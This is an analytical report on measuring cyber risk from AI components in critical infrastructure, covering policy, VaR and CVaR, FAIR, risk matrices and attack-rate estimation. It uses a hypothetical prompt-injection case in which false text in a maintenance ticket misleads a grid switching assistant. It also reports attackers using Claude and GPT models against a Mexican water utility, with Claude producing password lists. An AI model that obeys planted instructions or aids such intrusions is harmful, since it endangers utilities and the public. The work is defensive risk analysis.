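MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has proposed that the government define unacceptable consequences before anyone decides whether to use AI for a function or how far to go in securing it. Under the proposal, which Chris Sledjeski sets out in *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023), officials would first identify the sectors that depend on AI. They would then identify the functions in those sectors whose disruption could seriously harm the economy, public health or national security, and finally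 the hardware and software behind those functions. Only that hardware and software would face new security requirements.

The approach follows a 2013 executive order under which the US government listed companies where a cyber incident could be catastrophic. Officials used broad scenarios because they only needed to know the damage's order of magnitude. For AI, the cutoff could be a number of deaths, an amount of economic damage or the loss of a function vital to the country. Sledjeski concedes that any such cutoff is partly arbitrary and recommends reusing the government's existing ones for consistency. However, the Department of Homeland Security does not publish its cutoffs, so electricity customers cannot find out which blackouts their government considers unacceptable.

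The proposal's great practical advantage is that people can apply it without knowing the attack rate. It also settles what counts as a serious failure. But a severity cutoff doesn't limit how often such failures happen. If the cutoff were 100,000 homes without power for a day, the list would include both an assistant that could cause such a blackout once in 50 years and one that could cause it once in 50,000 years, without showing that the first needs far more work.

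A cutoff for each company could also miss a weakness that many companies share. Forty small distributors might each fall below the cutoff while all using the same model. For this reason, MITRE suggests paying special attention to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many products depend on.

### What current rules and guidance require

None of the main official documents on AI in infrastructure sets a tolerable rate of serious failures. In their joint principles of December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to choose their own thresholds for switching from AI back to conventional systems. They give one firm piece of advice, that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. In their worked example of a model that predicts generator failures, they set numerical targets for the benefits, such as 25 percent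 less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, but ask only that false alarms be "rare". The operator therefore decides how much risk is tolerable, but may bear only a small part of the loss.

NIST is working on several documents. The closest to this subject is a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which Sheh and Stanley outlined in an April 2026 concept note. The profile should help operators tell developers and suppliers what they require, including predictable behaviour, gradual rather than sudden loss of performance, and a safe state after failure. Sheh and Stanley promise measurable steps but propose no tolerable level of risk. NIST does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026.

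*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is the preliminary draft of a separate NIST profile for organisations of all kinds. It covers securing AI, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks made with AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft gives each security outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3. An operator can use these priorities to decide what to do first, but not to judge when it has done enough.

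NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a draft on managing technology risk across a whole organisation. In the draft, NIST encourages organisations to quantify risks from OT, AI and other technology in financial and mission terms, so that executives can compare them with other business risks. The executives would still decide how much risk to tolerate. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that a September 2026 executive order directs US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so readers may need to search the draft for that term instead.

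The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on providers of high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level and achieve an appropriate level of cybersecurity. They must also test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, which the Act lets them choose.

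These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved their start for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, they start on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late. High-risk systems already in use when the duties start are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, so a distributor that installs a system in November 2027 might avoid the duties for years.

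Many AI systems in infrastructure will probably never come under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the European Commission's draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk cover a system only if the government has designated its operator as a critical entity, so the same model could be high-risk at one utility but not at another. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes AI that only informs, optimises or provides cybersecurity. The Commission gives an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example of one that qualifies.

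Under this reading, the distributor's load forecaster and anomaly detector would both be exempt. The switching assistant is harder to classify because the amending regulation excludes systems meant solely for user assistance, but the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* still includes components whose failure endangers people or property. The assistant would probably be exempt too, although its advice could black out part of a city. The law classifies a system largely by its intended purpose, whereas r depends on what happens when an attacker makes the system do something else.

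International standards may eventually provide numbers for part of the problem. The American National Standards Institute's *Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure* describes work on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for AI in functional safety. The working group includes the committee behind IEC 61508 and its safety integrity level (SIL) scale, and is building on a 2024 technical report about using AI inside safety functions and using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. Even if the group attaches failure rates to AI, those rates would cover random faults and ordinary model errors but not attacks.

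### Numerical or qualitative targets

Muhammad Ali Khan, an OT security specialist writing for ANSI, wants a common assessment method so that regulators can compare operators and operators can demonstrate accountability, though he does not insist that it use numbers. Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen insist on numbers in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016), arguing that verbal grades and colour-coded matrices hide uncertainty without reducing it, and that trained experts can give useful probability ranges even when data are scarce.

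Evidence from US rules supports the case for outcome-based targets. Researchers at George Mason University examined 292 US policy documents on critical infrastructure from 2000 to 2025. Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety* (2026) reports that the obligations centred on plans, staffing and paperwork. Of the duties to withstand an attack or failure, 87 percent referred to outside technical standards, most often general IT catalogues that omit physical hazard analysis. Seven of the eight recovery duties for physical systems amounted to notifying the government. Compliance can also create a hazard, as when strict account lockouts on building-control devices kept operators out during emergencies in 2023. Under a limit on blackouts, such a lockout would at least count as a problem if it prolonged one.

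The case for qualitative targets rests mainly on the limits of the data. Braband advises against calculating security risks, partly because attacks are not random. MITRE expects that the data needed to set clear numerical thresholds will often be missing. Crichton and colleagues found that nobody knows how many operators in finance, energy and water use AI or what they use it for, and that these sectors have no settled definition of an AI incident. They also note that many uses are too specialised for a common framework, and that smaller operators lack the staff and money to manage AI risk well. If a small water company is asked for a probability, it may just copy a consultant's figure.

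Most of these objections apply to estimating r, not to choosing B. The British government could decide on three hours a year without knowing when the next power station would break down, and a regulator can decide that a city should lose power at most once a century without knowing how many attackers there are. An operator that cannot show it meets the limit can restrict what the component is allowed to do, which lowers g. Engineers can often judge the effect of such a restriction better than they can predict attacks.

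The worry about false precision is more serious when B is very small. The earlier example of the switching assistant assumed two attempts a year, with one compromise in twenty causing the failure. On those figures, testers would need about 30,000 realistic attempts without a success to show with 95 percent confidence that r is below one in 100,000 a year. Few operators could run that many, and an analyst under pressure could get the same result on paper by assuming fewer attacks. A regulator would learn more from a budget large enough to check by testing, alongside a few outright bans that need no estimate, such as a ban on using language models in safety decisions.

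## Measures of risk and how they combine

A budget for serious failures limits their number, so a blackout that barely qualifies as serious counts the same as one ten times worse. Anyone setting aside money, buying insurance or choosing between two safeguards also needs to know how large the losses could be. Let L be the total loss in one year. Before the year begins, we know only roughly how likely each value of L is. A risk measure summarizes those likelihoods as a number or a curve, and two measures can rank the same components in opposite orders.

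### Five measures of a year's loss

The table gives invented estimates of what attacks on the hypothetical distributor's AI components could cost in a year. For simplicity, there is at most one loss a year.

| Loss | Chance in a year | Chance of losing at least this much | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | 14.1% | $100,000 |
| $10 million | 3% | 4.1% | $300,000 |
| $30 million | 1% | 1.1% | $300,000 |
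| $300 million | 0.1% | 0.1% | $300,000 |

The **expected yearly loss** is the sum of the last column:

**E[L] = Σ (chance × loss) = $1 million**

This measure suits decisions about safeguards against frequent, affordable losses. A filter that halves every probability in the table saves $500,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying at $200,000.

The **frequency of a defined failure** is r = λpg, the measure used for the risk budget B. If a serious failure is any loss of $30 million or more, its frequency in the table is 0.011 a year. Regulators can set limits on this frequency without first agreeing on the price of a death or an hour without power.

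The **loss exceedance curve** plots the third column against the first:

**S(x) = P(L ≥ x)**

The area under the curve equals the expected loss. The curve is useful for deciding how much insurance to buy and for judging whether a company would survive a large loss. For example, if a loss of $25 million would bankrupt the distributor, its chance of bankruptcy is 1.1 percent a year. Frequency–casualty curves are similar but show deaths instead of financial losses.

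**Value at risk (VaR)** is the loss that L does not exceed with a stated probability α:

**VaR_α = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α**

Losses above $1 million occur in 4.1 percent of years, so the 95 percent VaR is $1 million. The 99 percent VaR is $30 million. VaR suits a treasurer deciding how much cash to keep available to cover losses in all but the worst years.

**Conditional value at risk (CVaR)**, the measure behind a tail-loss target, covers those worst years:

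**CVaR_α = the average of L over the worst (1 − α) share of outcomes**

The worst 5 percent of years contain all the losses of $10 million or more and a few of $1 million. The average loss in those years, the CVaR, is $18.2 million. CVaR is suitable for setting a limit on disastrous losses because it rises with the size of the worst losses.

If the $300 million loss is three times as likely as the distributor thinks, the expected loss rises to $1.6 million and the CVaR to $30.1 million, but the 95 percent VaR stays at $1 million. VaR is stable, and therefore easy to estimate, because it leaves out how bad the worst years are. CVaR is harder to estimate because it depends most on the events with the least evidence.

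### Why expected loss misleads for rare disasters

NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a guide to including cyber risk in enterprise risk management (ERM), gives the example of a health database. The organisation estimates a 70 percent chance that a known group will target the database and a 30 percent chance that such an attack would succeed, for a combined probability of 21 percent. The loss would be $1.3 million if the attackers destroyed the data and $2.5 million if they disclosed it, so the guide gives an exposure of $273,000 to $525,000. The actual loss would fall outside that range. The organisation will probably lose nothing, but a successful attack would lose it at least $1.3 million, so a reserve of $525,000 would be either unnecessary or much too small.

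Averages work well for losses that recur. NIST points out that a moderate event every week may cost more over time than a rare major one. But a company benefits from a good long-run average only if it survives the bad years. The Open Group, a technology standards consortium, therefore distinguishes an organisation's capacity for loss, which is how much it can lose and remain solvent, from its tolerance, which is how much its managers are willing to lose.

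Records are also a poor guide to the average when most of it comes from rare events. Over 20 years, about 98 percent of companies facing the distributor's risks would not have had the $300 million loss. Even with perfect records of the smaller losses, those companies would estimate the expected loss at about $700,000 instead of $1 million.

People buy insurance because they care about how much losses vary, not only about the average. The Open Group's *Open FAIR™ Risk Analysis Process Guide* explains that an insured company still pays roughly the average cost through its premiums but transfers the variation around it. This protects the company's accounts without making blackouts any less frequent. An electricity distributor could therefore buy a policy that keeps the CVaR of its own losses below a ceiling and still exceed any sensible limit on blackouts.

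### Adding up components

Expected losses always add. If two components have expected losses of $4 million each, the total is $8 million, whether or not they tend to fail together. Expected numbers of failures also add, provided nobody counts one blackout under two components. The VaRs of individual components don't always add up to the VaR of the whole system.

If two components each have a 4 percent chance a year of causing a loss of 100, each has a 95 percent VaR of 0, because it causes no loss in 96 percent of years. If their losses are independent, the pair causes no loss in 0.96² = 92.16 percent of years. This is less than 95 percent, so the pair's 95 percent VaR is 100.

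The CVaR of one component is 80, because the worst 5 percent of years consist of 4 percent with a loss of 100 and 1 percent with no loss. For the pair, both fail in 0.16 percent of years, and the other 4.84 percent of the worst years have a loss of 100:

**(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2**

| | One component | Sum of the two | Pair, independent | Pair, always failing together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
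| Expected loss | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 95% VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 95% CVaR | 80 | 160 | 103.2 | 160 |

If an operator gave each component a VaR limit of 0, both would meet it, but the pair would have a VaR of 100. In the last column, one shared weakness brings both components down at once. This makes the worst loss more likely, yet the VaR of the pair falls back to 0, because a 4 percent chance of losing 200 lies outside the 95 percent of years that VaR covers.

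Adding CVaR shares is safe because the CVaR of a pair of components never exceeds the sum of their two CVaRs, however their failures are connected. In the worst 5 percent of years for the pair, each component's average loss cannot exceed its average in its own worst 5 percent of years. If each component stays within a share of 80, the pair's CVaR therefore stays within 160. Some of this allowance is wasted when the components are independent, since they then use only 103.2 of the 160.

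### The FAIR method

All these measures require an estimate of how likely each loss is. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for making that estimate from ranges. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call it the most mature attempt so far to apply insurance mathematics to cyber risk. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* defines FAIR's factors, and a companion standard sets out five stages.

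First, the analyst describes a single loss scenario. In the distributor's scenario, a criminal group plants false text in a maintenance ticket, the assistant recommends a wrong switching action, and 150,000 homes lose power for ten hours. The Open Group advises writing separate scenarios for attackers who differ greatly in skill or in how often they attack, to avoid averaging amateurs and experts together.

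Second, the analyst estimates how often the loss will happen. FAIR multiplies the threat event frequency, which corresponds to λ, by the vulnerability, the chance that an attempt ends in the loss. For a blackout, vulnerability combines p and g. If there are no data on success rates, the analyst can compare attackers with defences:

**Vulnerability = P(threat capability > resistance strength)**

FAIR expresses both attackers' capability and the strength of controls as percentiles of the population of attackers. If a group's members are spread evenly between the 60th and 100th percentiles and the controls stop anyone up to the 90th, the vulnerability is 10/40, or 25 percent.

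Analysts enter ranges, each wide enough to contain the true value nine times out of ten. To test a range, they imagine choosing between two bets that each pay $1,000. The first pays if the true value falls within the range, and the second pays if a wheel that is 90 percent black stops on black. An analyst who prefers the wheel should widen the range.

The third measure is the size of the loss. FAIR separates the primary loss, such as repairs, from the secondary loss that follows if customers, regulators or others react. If repairs cost the distributor $1 million and there is a 40 percent chance of $5 million in fines and compensation, its average loss per blackout is $3 million.

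In the fourth stage, the analyst runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each factor, calculates the loss in one possible year, and repeats this thousands of times. The exceedance curve shows, for each amount x, the share of simulated years with a loss of at least x. The analyst can read the VaR from this curve and use it to calculate the CVaR. In the fifth stage, the analyst changes the factors that a proposed safeguard would affect, runs the simulation again, and compares the reduction in loss with the safeguard's cost.

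The failure rate already shows the effect of combining ranges. The distributor's ranges below assume that the factors are independent and that each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given multiple as too low by the same multiple (a lognormal distribution).

| | Low (5%) | Middle | High (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (λ) | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Success probability (p) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
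| Consequence probability (g) | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Blackouts a year (r) | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.028 |

Multiplying the three high values would give 0.144 blackouts a year, five times the figure in the last row. The figure in the last row is lower because all three factors are unlikely to be that bad at once. The average of r is 0.0076, more than twice the middle value, because a few very high draws pull it up. This is below a budget of 0.01, but the true rate has about a one in five chance of exceeding the budget, so the assistant fails the cautious rule U(r) ≤ B.

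### Limits of FAIR for AI components

The standard assumes that the factors are independent, yet it also states that attackers are more likely to act when a target looks easy. This link can be strong for AI components, since a published trick for misleading a model makes attacks both more frequent and more likely to succeed. For example, the assistant might face one attempt a year with p = 0.02 in nine years out of ten, and ten attempts with p = 0.4 in the tenth year, after such a publication. Multiplying the average λ by the average p then gives 0.11 compromises a year, while the true average is 0.42.

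Jackson and colleagues similarly criticise some FAIR-style models for missing dependencies that a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities, can represent. However, a network needs many more probabilities, which experts find hard to estimate. For a single component, it may be enough to analyse an ordinary year and the year after a publication as separate scenarios.

Attacker percentiles are a weak basis for measuring risk in AI components. The Open Group concedes that security controls have no basic unit of strength comparable to the breaking load of a rope. An attack that only the top few percent of attackers could devise last month may now be available as text that anyone can paste into a ticket. Jackson and colleagues note that FAIR was designed for human attackers with fairly stable abilities and cannot represent the rapid progress of AI systems. An operator who estimates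 p directly from tests can avoid the percentiles, but will still have to repeat the tests.

FAIR also counts only losses to the asset's owner. In the distributor's analysis, a blackout that costs customers $30 million appears as a $3 million loss. A regulator could correct this by asking for a second calculation of the customers' losses.

Simulation is still possible for AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use the same basic product of frequency, probability and harm for attacks carried out with AI. They split the probability into the steps of an attack, ask experts for ranges, and link the estimates to indicators such as benchmark scores, so that analysts can update the estimates when a better model appears. Their method concerns misuse of AI, but a utility could link its own estimate of p to similar indicators to decide when it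 is out of date.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even if the distributor knew that r was exactly 0.0076, it could not know whether there would be a blackout next year. This is chance, often called aleatory uncertainty. The distributor also doesn't know whether r is 0.0003 or 0.028. This is uncertainty about the estimate, or epistemic uncertainty, and more evidence can reduce it.

The shape of the exceedance curve comes from chance, but the factors behind it are uncertain, and each plausible set of factors gives a different curve. An analyst can separate chance from uncertainty by running a simulation with two loops. The outer loop draws values of λ, p and g, and the inner loop simulates thousands of years with those values held fixed, which produces a band of curves. Testing the assistant can narrow the band, but the true curve moves only if the system changes.

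Many simulations use a single loop, which merges the two kinds of uncertainty. For rare events, the chance of a blackout next year then depends almost entirely on the average of r. A distributor that knows r is 0.0076 and one that has only the wide range in the table will get almost the same curve, although only the first can show that it meets a budget of 0.01.

The difference grows when many operators use the same component. If 40 distributors each have a known r of 0.0076, together they can expect 0.3 blackouts a year. If they share an unknown r, the total could be one blackout in 80 years or more than one a year. Adding distributors does not average out this error.

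In an example from a NIST guide, security leaders estimate a 50 to 70 percent chance of an attack on a payroll system and a loss of $1.7 million to $2.4 million. The guide suggests reporting an exposure of $1.02 million to $1.44 million, which leaves out the uncertainty about the chance of an attack by fixing it at 60 percent. Letting both the chance and the loss vary would give a range of $850,000 to $1.68 million.

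A low risk estimate can also depend on a single assumption. The Open Group calls a risk "fragile" if it is low only because one safeguard works, and "unstable" if it is low only because few people attack. If a tired operator is the only safeguard against an AI assistant's bad advice, the risk is fragile, even if last year's figures were good.

### Severity scores and risk matrices

Few organisations do this. Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components*, observe that most current approaches to AI risk remain qualitative and often use only a risk matrix. Security teams also use severity scores such as CVSS to decide which flaws to fix first. CVSS scores range from 0 to 10, with 7.0 to 8.9 rated high and 9.0 or more rated critical.

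OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing a version for AI agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March. It starts from the CVSS score C and closes part of the gap to 10:

**AIVSS = [C + (10 − C) × (F/10) × T] × M**

F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as autonomy, access to tools, memory and the ability to modify itself. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

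If the flaw that lets false tickets mislead the distributor's assistant has C = 6, F = 2.5, T = 0.97 and M = 1, the score is 7.0. Letting the assistant operate breakers might raise F to 5 and the score to 7.9, which is still "high". An assessor should also raise C, because CVSS version 4 counts damage to connected systems. With C = 8, the score becomes 9.0, or "critical". Meanwhile g may have risen from 0.05 to nearly 1, making blackouts almost 20 times as likely. The score moves in the right direction, but an assessor could not work out the size of that increase from it. The score also understates the effect of safeguards, since an interlock that stops 99 percent of dangerous commands can lower it by at most a third. OWASP describes that limit as provisional.

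OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they only rank flaws, and tells users not to average them. Yet OWASP's formula adds to and multiplies CVSS scores, which are also ordinal. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a page for a related tool, avoids this by sorting the scores into groups instead of doing arithmetic on them.

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood categories on one side and severity categories on the other, and each cell gives a priority. Many organisations number the categories and multiply or add the numbers. Say the assistant has likelihood 2 and severity 4, and the load forecaster has likelihood 3 and severity 2:

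| | Product | Sum | Product, relabelled | Sum, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Forecaster | 6 | 5 | 10 | 7 |

The last two columns relabel the likelihood categories 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 2, 5, 6, 7. The relabeling keeps the categories in the same order and changes nothing about the components, but the forecaster now ranks first.

Defining each category as a range of real frequencies and losses removes the arbitrary labels, but scoring still rounds off differences within each range. If likelihood 2 means once in 10 to 100 years and severity 4 means $10 million to $100 million, the assistant might cause a $30 million loss every 80 years, or $375,000 a year. If the other categories also span a factor of ten, the forecaster might cause a $900,000 loss in four years out of five, or $720,000 a year, and still score lower than the assistant. The distributor might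 have good reason to rank the assistant first because of its worst case, but it would need a measure such as CVaR to justify that ranking.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent. He also found that they can be "worse than useless" when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. For example, a matrix might score frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and divide each scale at 0.5. Among risks whose two scores add up to 0.75, one with scores of 0.6 and 0.15 is rated medium because one score is high, although their product is only 0.09. Another with scores of 0.4 and 0.35 is rated low, although their product is 0.14. Every low-rated risk in this group is greater than every medium-rated one, so choosing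 between them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix. This pattern is a realistic concern for power systems, which have many small disturbances and few large blackouts.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discusses 24 problems and recommends replacing risk matrices with fully quantitative methods. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) acknowledges their many limitations but finds them very effective for producing timely results in a workshop. NIST also accepts that a cheap qualitative analysis may be the right choice if it identifies the most important risks.

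The practical defence is convincing for triage, which means deciding what to examine first. A team with 60 possible attacks and one afternoon cannot simulate them all, and a matrix will usually separate a frequent, severe attack from a rare, mild one. An AIVSS score can also help the team decide what to do. When a minor software flaw gets a high score, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy or access before working on the flaw. But two "medium" ratings cannot be added and compared with a budget of 0.01 blackouts a year. A team that uses a matrix should also estimate r for a few of the risks it rated low, because nobody is likely to look at those again.

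## How often an AI component will be attacked

Nobody can run an experiment to find out how many attackers will target a component next year, although testers can measure how often attacks succeed and engineers can study what a compromise would lead to. An analyst therefore has to estimate the attack rate λ from records of past incidents, expert judgement or a model of what attackers want. Each method is weak for AI components, but for different reasons, so they work best together.

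### What counts as an attempt

An analyst has to define an attempt before counting any. Between September and November 2025, the network company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial controllers at 14,426 internet addresses, or about 65 requests a year per address, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). The attempts to write to controllers, which could change what equipment does, all came from one machine. An exposed controller's λ could be about 65 or close to zero, depending on whether read requests count as attempts.

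The definition also affects p. Suppose an attacker tries 20 differently worded tickets on the hypothetical distributor's switching assistant, and each independently has a 3 percent chance of misleading it. The analyst can treat this as 20 attempts with p = 0.03 or as one campaign with p = 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46. Either is usable, but counting campaigns while using the p for a single attempt would understate the risk about fifteenfold.

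### Incident records

To calculate an attack rate from records, an analyst needs the number of attacks and the number of component-years the records cover. This method works well for accidents. Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, estimate a company's fire risk from fire brigade records in the Spanish city of Vitoria. The records list 147 fires in 6,467 building-years, or about 2.3 percent a year, and the yearly count stayed between 28 and 32.

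There appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker compromising an AI component inside OT, although several incidents come close.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies, including the water utility that serves Monterrey. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that the security company Dragos analysed 350 scripts and other traces of the attack. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the data collected. The attacker was looking for data to steal until Claude's output identified an industrial gateway as a valuable target. Claude then produced lists of likely passwords, but none worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway.

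The Monterrey intruder used AI to carry out the attack, so the incident doesn't count as an attack on an AI component. It wouldn't even count towards λ for an anomaly detector like the distributor's, because the intruder never reached the control network.

Falsified results can go unnoticed for years. The Fast16 malware spread through Windows networks and corrupted the results of engineering simulations without the engineers noticing. Help Net Security reports that its core components date from 2005, about twenty years before researchers at SentinelLabs uncovered it. Fast16 did not target AI, but a manipulated forecasting model would also produce plausible wrong numbers.

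A record with no attacks still contains some information. Suppose 40 distributors have each used a similar assistant for two years without recording an attack, which makes T = 80 component-years. If operators notice a share d of all attempts, the 95 percent upper bound on the attack rate is:

**λ ≤ 3 / (T × d)**

If they notice every attempt, λ is at most 0.04 a year, far below the two attempts a year that the distributor assumed. But if they notice fewer than about 2 percent of attempts, the clean record is compatible with two a year. They might notice so few because a failed attempt to mislead the assistant may leave only an odd sentence in an old ticket.

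Published records also consist mainly of successful attacks, so a rate based on them is closer to λ × p than to λ. If the analyst then multiplies that rate by a p of 0.1, the estimated risk will be ten times too small.

Attack rates can also change within months. Since at least March 2026, US agencies have been tracking a group they believe is linked to Iran. It uses the manufacturers' own software to connect to exposed controllers in water and energy systems, and has changed the figures on operators' screens. In August, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) described a spree of attacks on US water systems, also with suspects linked to Iran. An estimate based on 2025 records would have missed both developments. If an AI component reads the same falsified data, these attackers could compromise it without knowing it exists.

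### Structured expert judgement

With so few records, analysts ask experts to estimate λ. Each expert receives a precise question and background evidence, then gives a best guess and a range, which are used to build a probability distribution for λ. Two 2025 studies used a protocol called IDEA, in which experts estimate alone, compare their reasons in a moderated discussion and then estimate again. The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically rather than pressing for consensus.

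In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot on one step of an attack. They asked how likely a cybercrime group would be to develop and deploy malware successfully if it had an AI model that could solve a given hacking exercise. The five exercises came from Cybench, a test that ranks tasks by how long the fastest human team needed. For these five, that time ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

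The experts started from a 25 percent chance of success without AI. They raised it to 30–35 percent with the models of early 2025 and to 40–65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven of the 20 people invited answered every question, and the organisers excluded two of those seven for misunderstanding what was asked.

The remaining five experts worked in two groups, which disagreed sharply. For the fourth task, final estimates were 55 to 60 percent in one group and 33 percent in the other. The first group thought such a model would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought performance on isolated puzzles is weak evidence about real operations, where many problems are interconnected. One expert in the first group moved from 40 to 55 percent after the discussion, so the result may depend partly on how the experts were grouped.

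The pilot estimated a chance of success, which is part of p. A larger study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, also estimated attack rates. It covers nine scenarios and calculates the number of attacks as the number of attackers times the attempts each makes in a year. The effect of AI on that number is the volume uplift:

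**Volume uplift = (attackers × attempts each, with AI) / (attackers × attempts each, without AI)**

Two scenarios involve sabotage of American electricity distributors, one with about 500,000 customers and one with 7 to 9 million. The study's nine human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the others, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts.

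In seven of the nine scenarios, the models available in October 2025 increased the estimated total risk, but more attempts per attacker were never the main reason. The obstacles given in the simulated experts' answers were the danger of being caught and a lack of infrastructure. For ransomware, a human expert said the hardest part is being accepted by an established criminal group. For electricity distributors, the estimates suggested that better AI would draw more attackers towards large companies relative to small ones.

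These results are least reliable for λ. Human experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and attempts than about probabilities, and one gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline. The simulated experts' estimates were within 6 percent of the humans' on average for probabilities but up to 70 percent lower for quantities. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The study also left out improvements in defence. AI has advanced so much since October 2025 that the study's estimates for more capable models are probably the better guide to late 2026.

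An infrastructure operator can still borrow the structure. For a single component, it becomes:

**λ = N × a × s / M**

N is the number of groups that attack such companies, a is the number of attempts each group makes in a year, M is the number of similar companies, and s is the share of attempts aimed at the component. If 40 groups each make 30 attempts a year, spread evenly over 300 distributors, each distributor faces four attempts a year. If half of those target the assistant, λ is 2. If AI increases the number of groups to 60 and each group's attempts to 60 a year, the volume uplift is 3 and λ rises to 6. Experts can challenge each of these figures separately, which is harder to do when they are given only λ.

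How the analyst combines the experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. If three experts put λ at 0.1, 1 and 10, the arithmetic mean is 3.7 and the geometric mean is 1. The expected number of failures depends on the arithmetic mean, and the highest estimate accounts for 90 percent of it. Anyone who uses the result should therefore see the individual estimates.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

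Attackers choose their targets rather than spreading their attempts evenly, and adversarial risk analysis tries to predict which ones they will choose. It models the problem only from the defender's point of view and treats whatever the defender doesn't know about the attacker as random. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, contrast it with classical game theory, which generally assumes that each side knows what the other believes. That assumption is unrealistic in security, where attackers hide their aims.

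For a given set of defences e, the analyst:

1. lists the attacker's options, including no attack;
2. draws one possible set of aims, costs and beliefs for the attacker from ranges that express the defender's uncertainty;
3. finds the option t with the highest expected payoff for that attacker;
4. repeats the draw thousands of times (a Monte Carlo simulation) and counts how often each option wins.

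The share of draws that an option wins is its estimated probability:

**p(t | e) = P(t is the attacker's best option, given defences e)**

*A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (Wang and Neil, 2021) gives a simple example without the random draws. An attack costs the attacker 100 and pays 200 if it succeeds. Without a defence, it succeeds 80 percent of the time, so the attacker expects a profit of 0.8 × 200 − 100 = 60. A defence lowers the success rate to 20 percent, and the attacker then expects to lose 60. The defence therefore cuts the probability of success, p, to a quarter of its previous value and also removes the reason to attack, so the attack frequency, λ, falls to zero.

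The distributor doesn't know who its attackers are. Suppose it considers three types, and each believes that an attack costs $100,000 and has a 30 percent chance of success against the assistant or 20 percent against the load forecaster. A saboteur values success at $1 million through the assistant and $300,000 through the forecaster. An extortionist expects $500,000 or $600,000. A dishonest electricity trader gains nothing from the assistant but $1 million from a false forecast. Better protection then cuts the chance of success against the assistant to 5 percent. The expected profits, in thousands of dollars, are:

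| Attacker | Share of attackers | Assistant | Forecaster | Choice | Assistant, better protected | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur | 30% | 200 | −40 | Assistant | −50 | No attack |
| Extortionist | 50% | 50 | 20 | Assistant | −75 | Forecaster |
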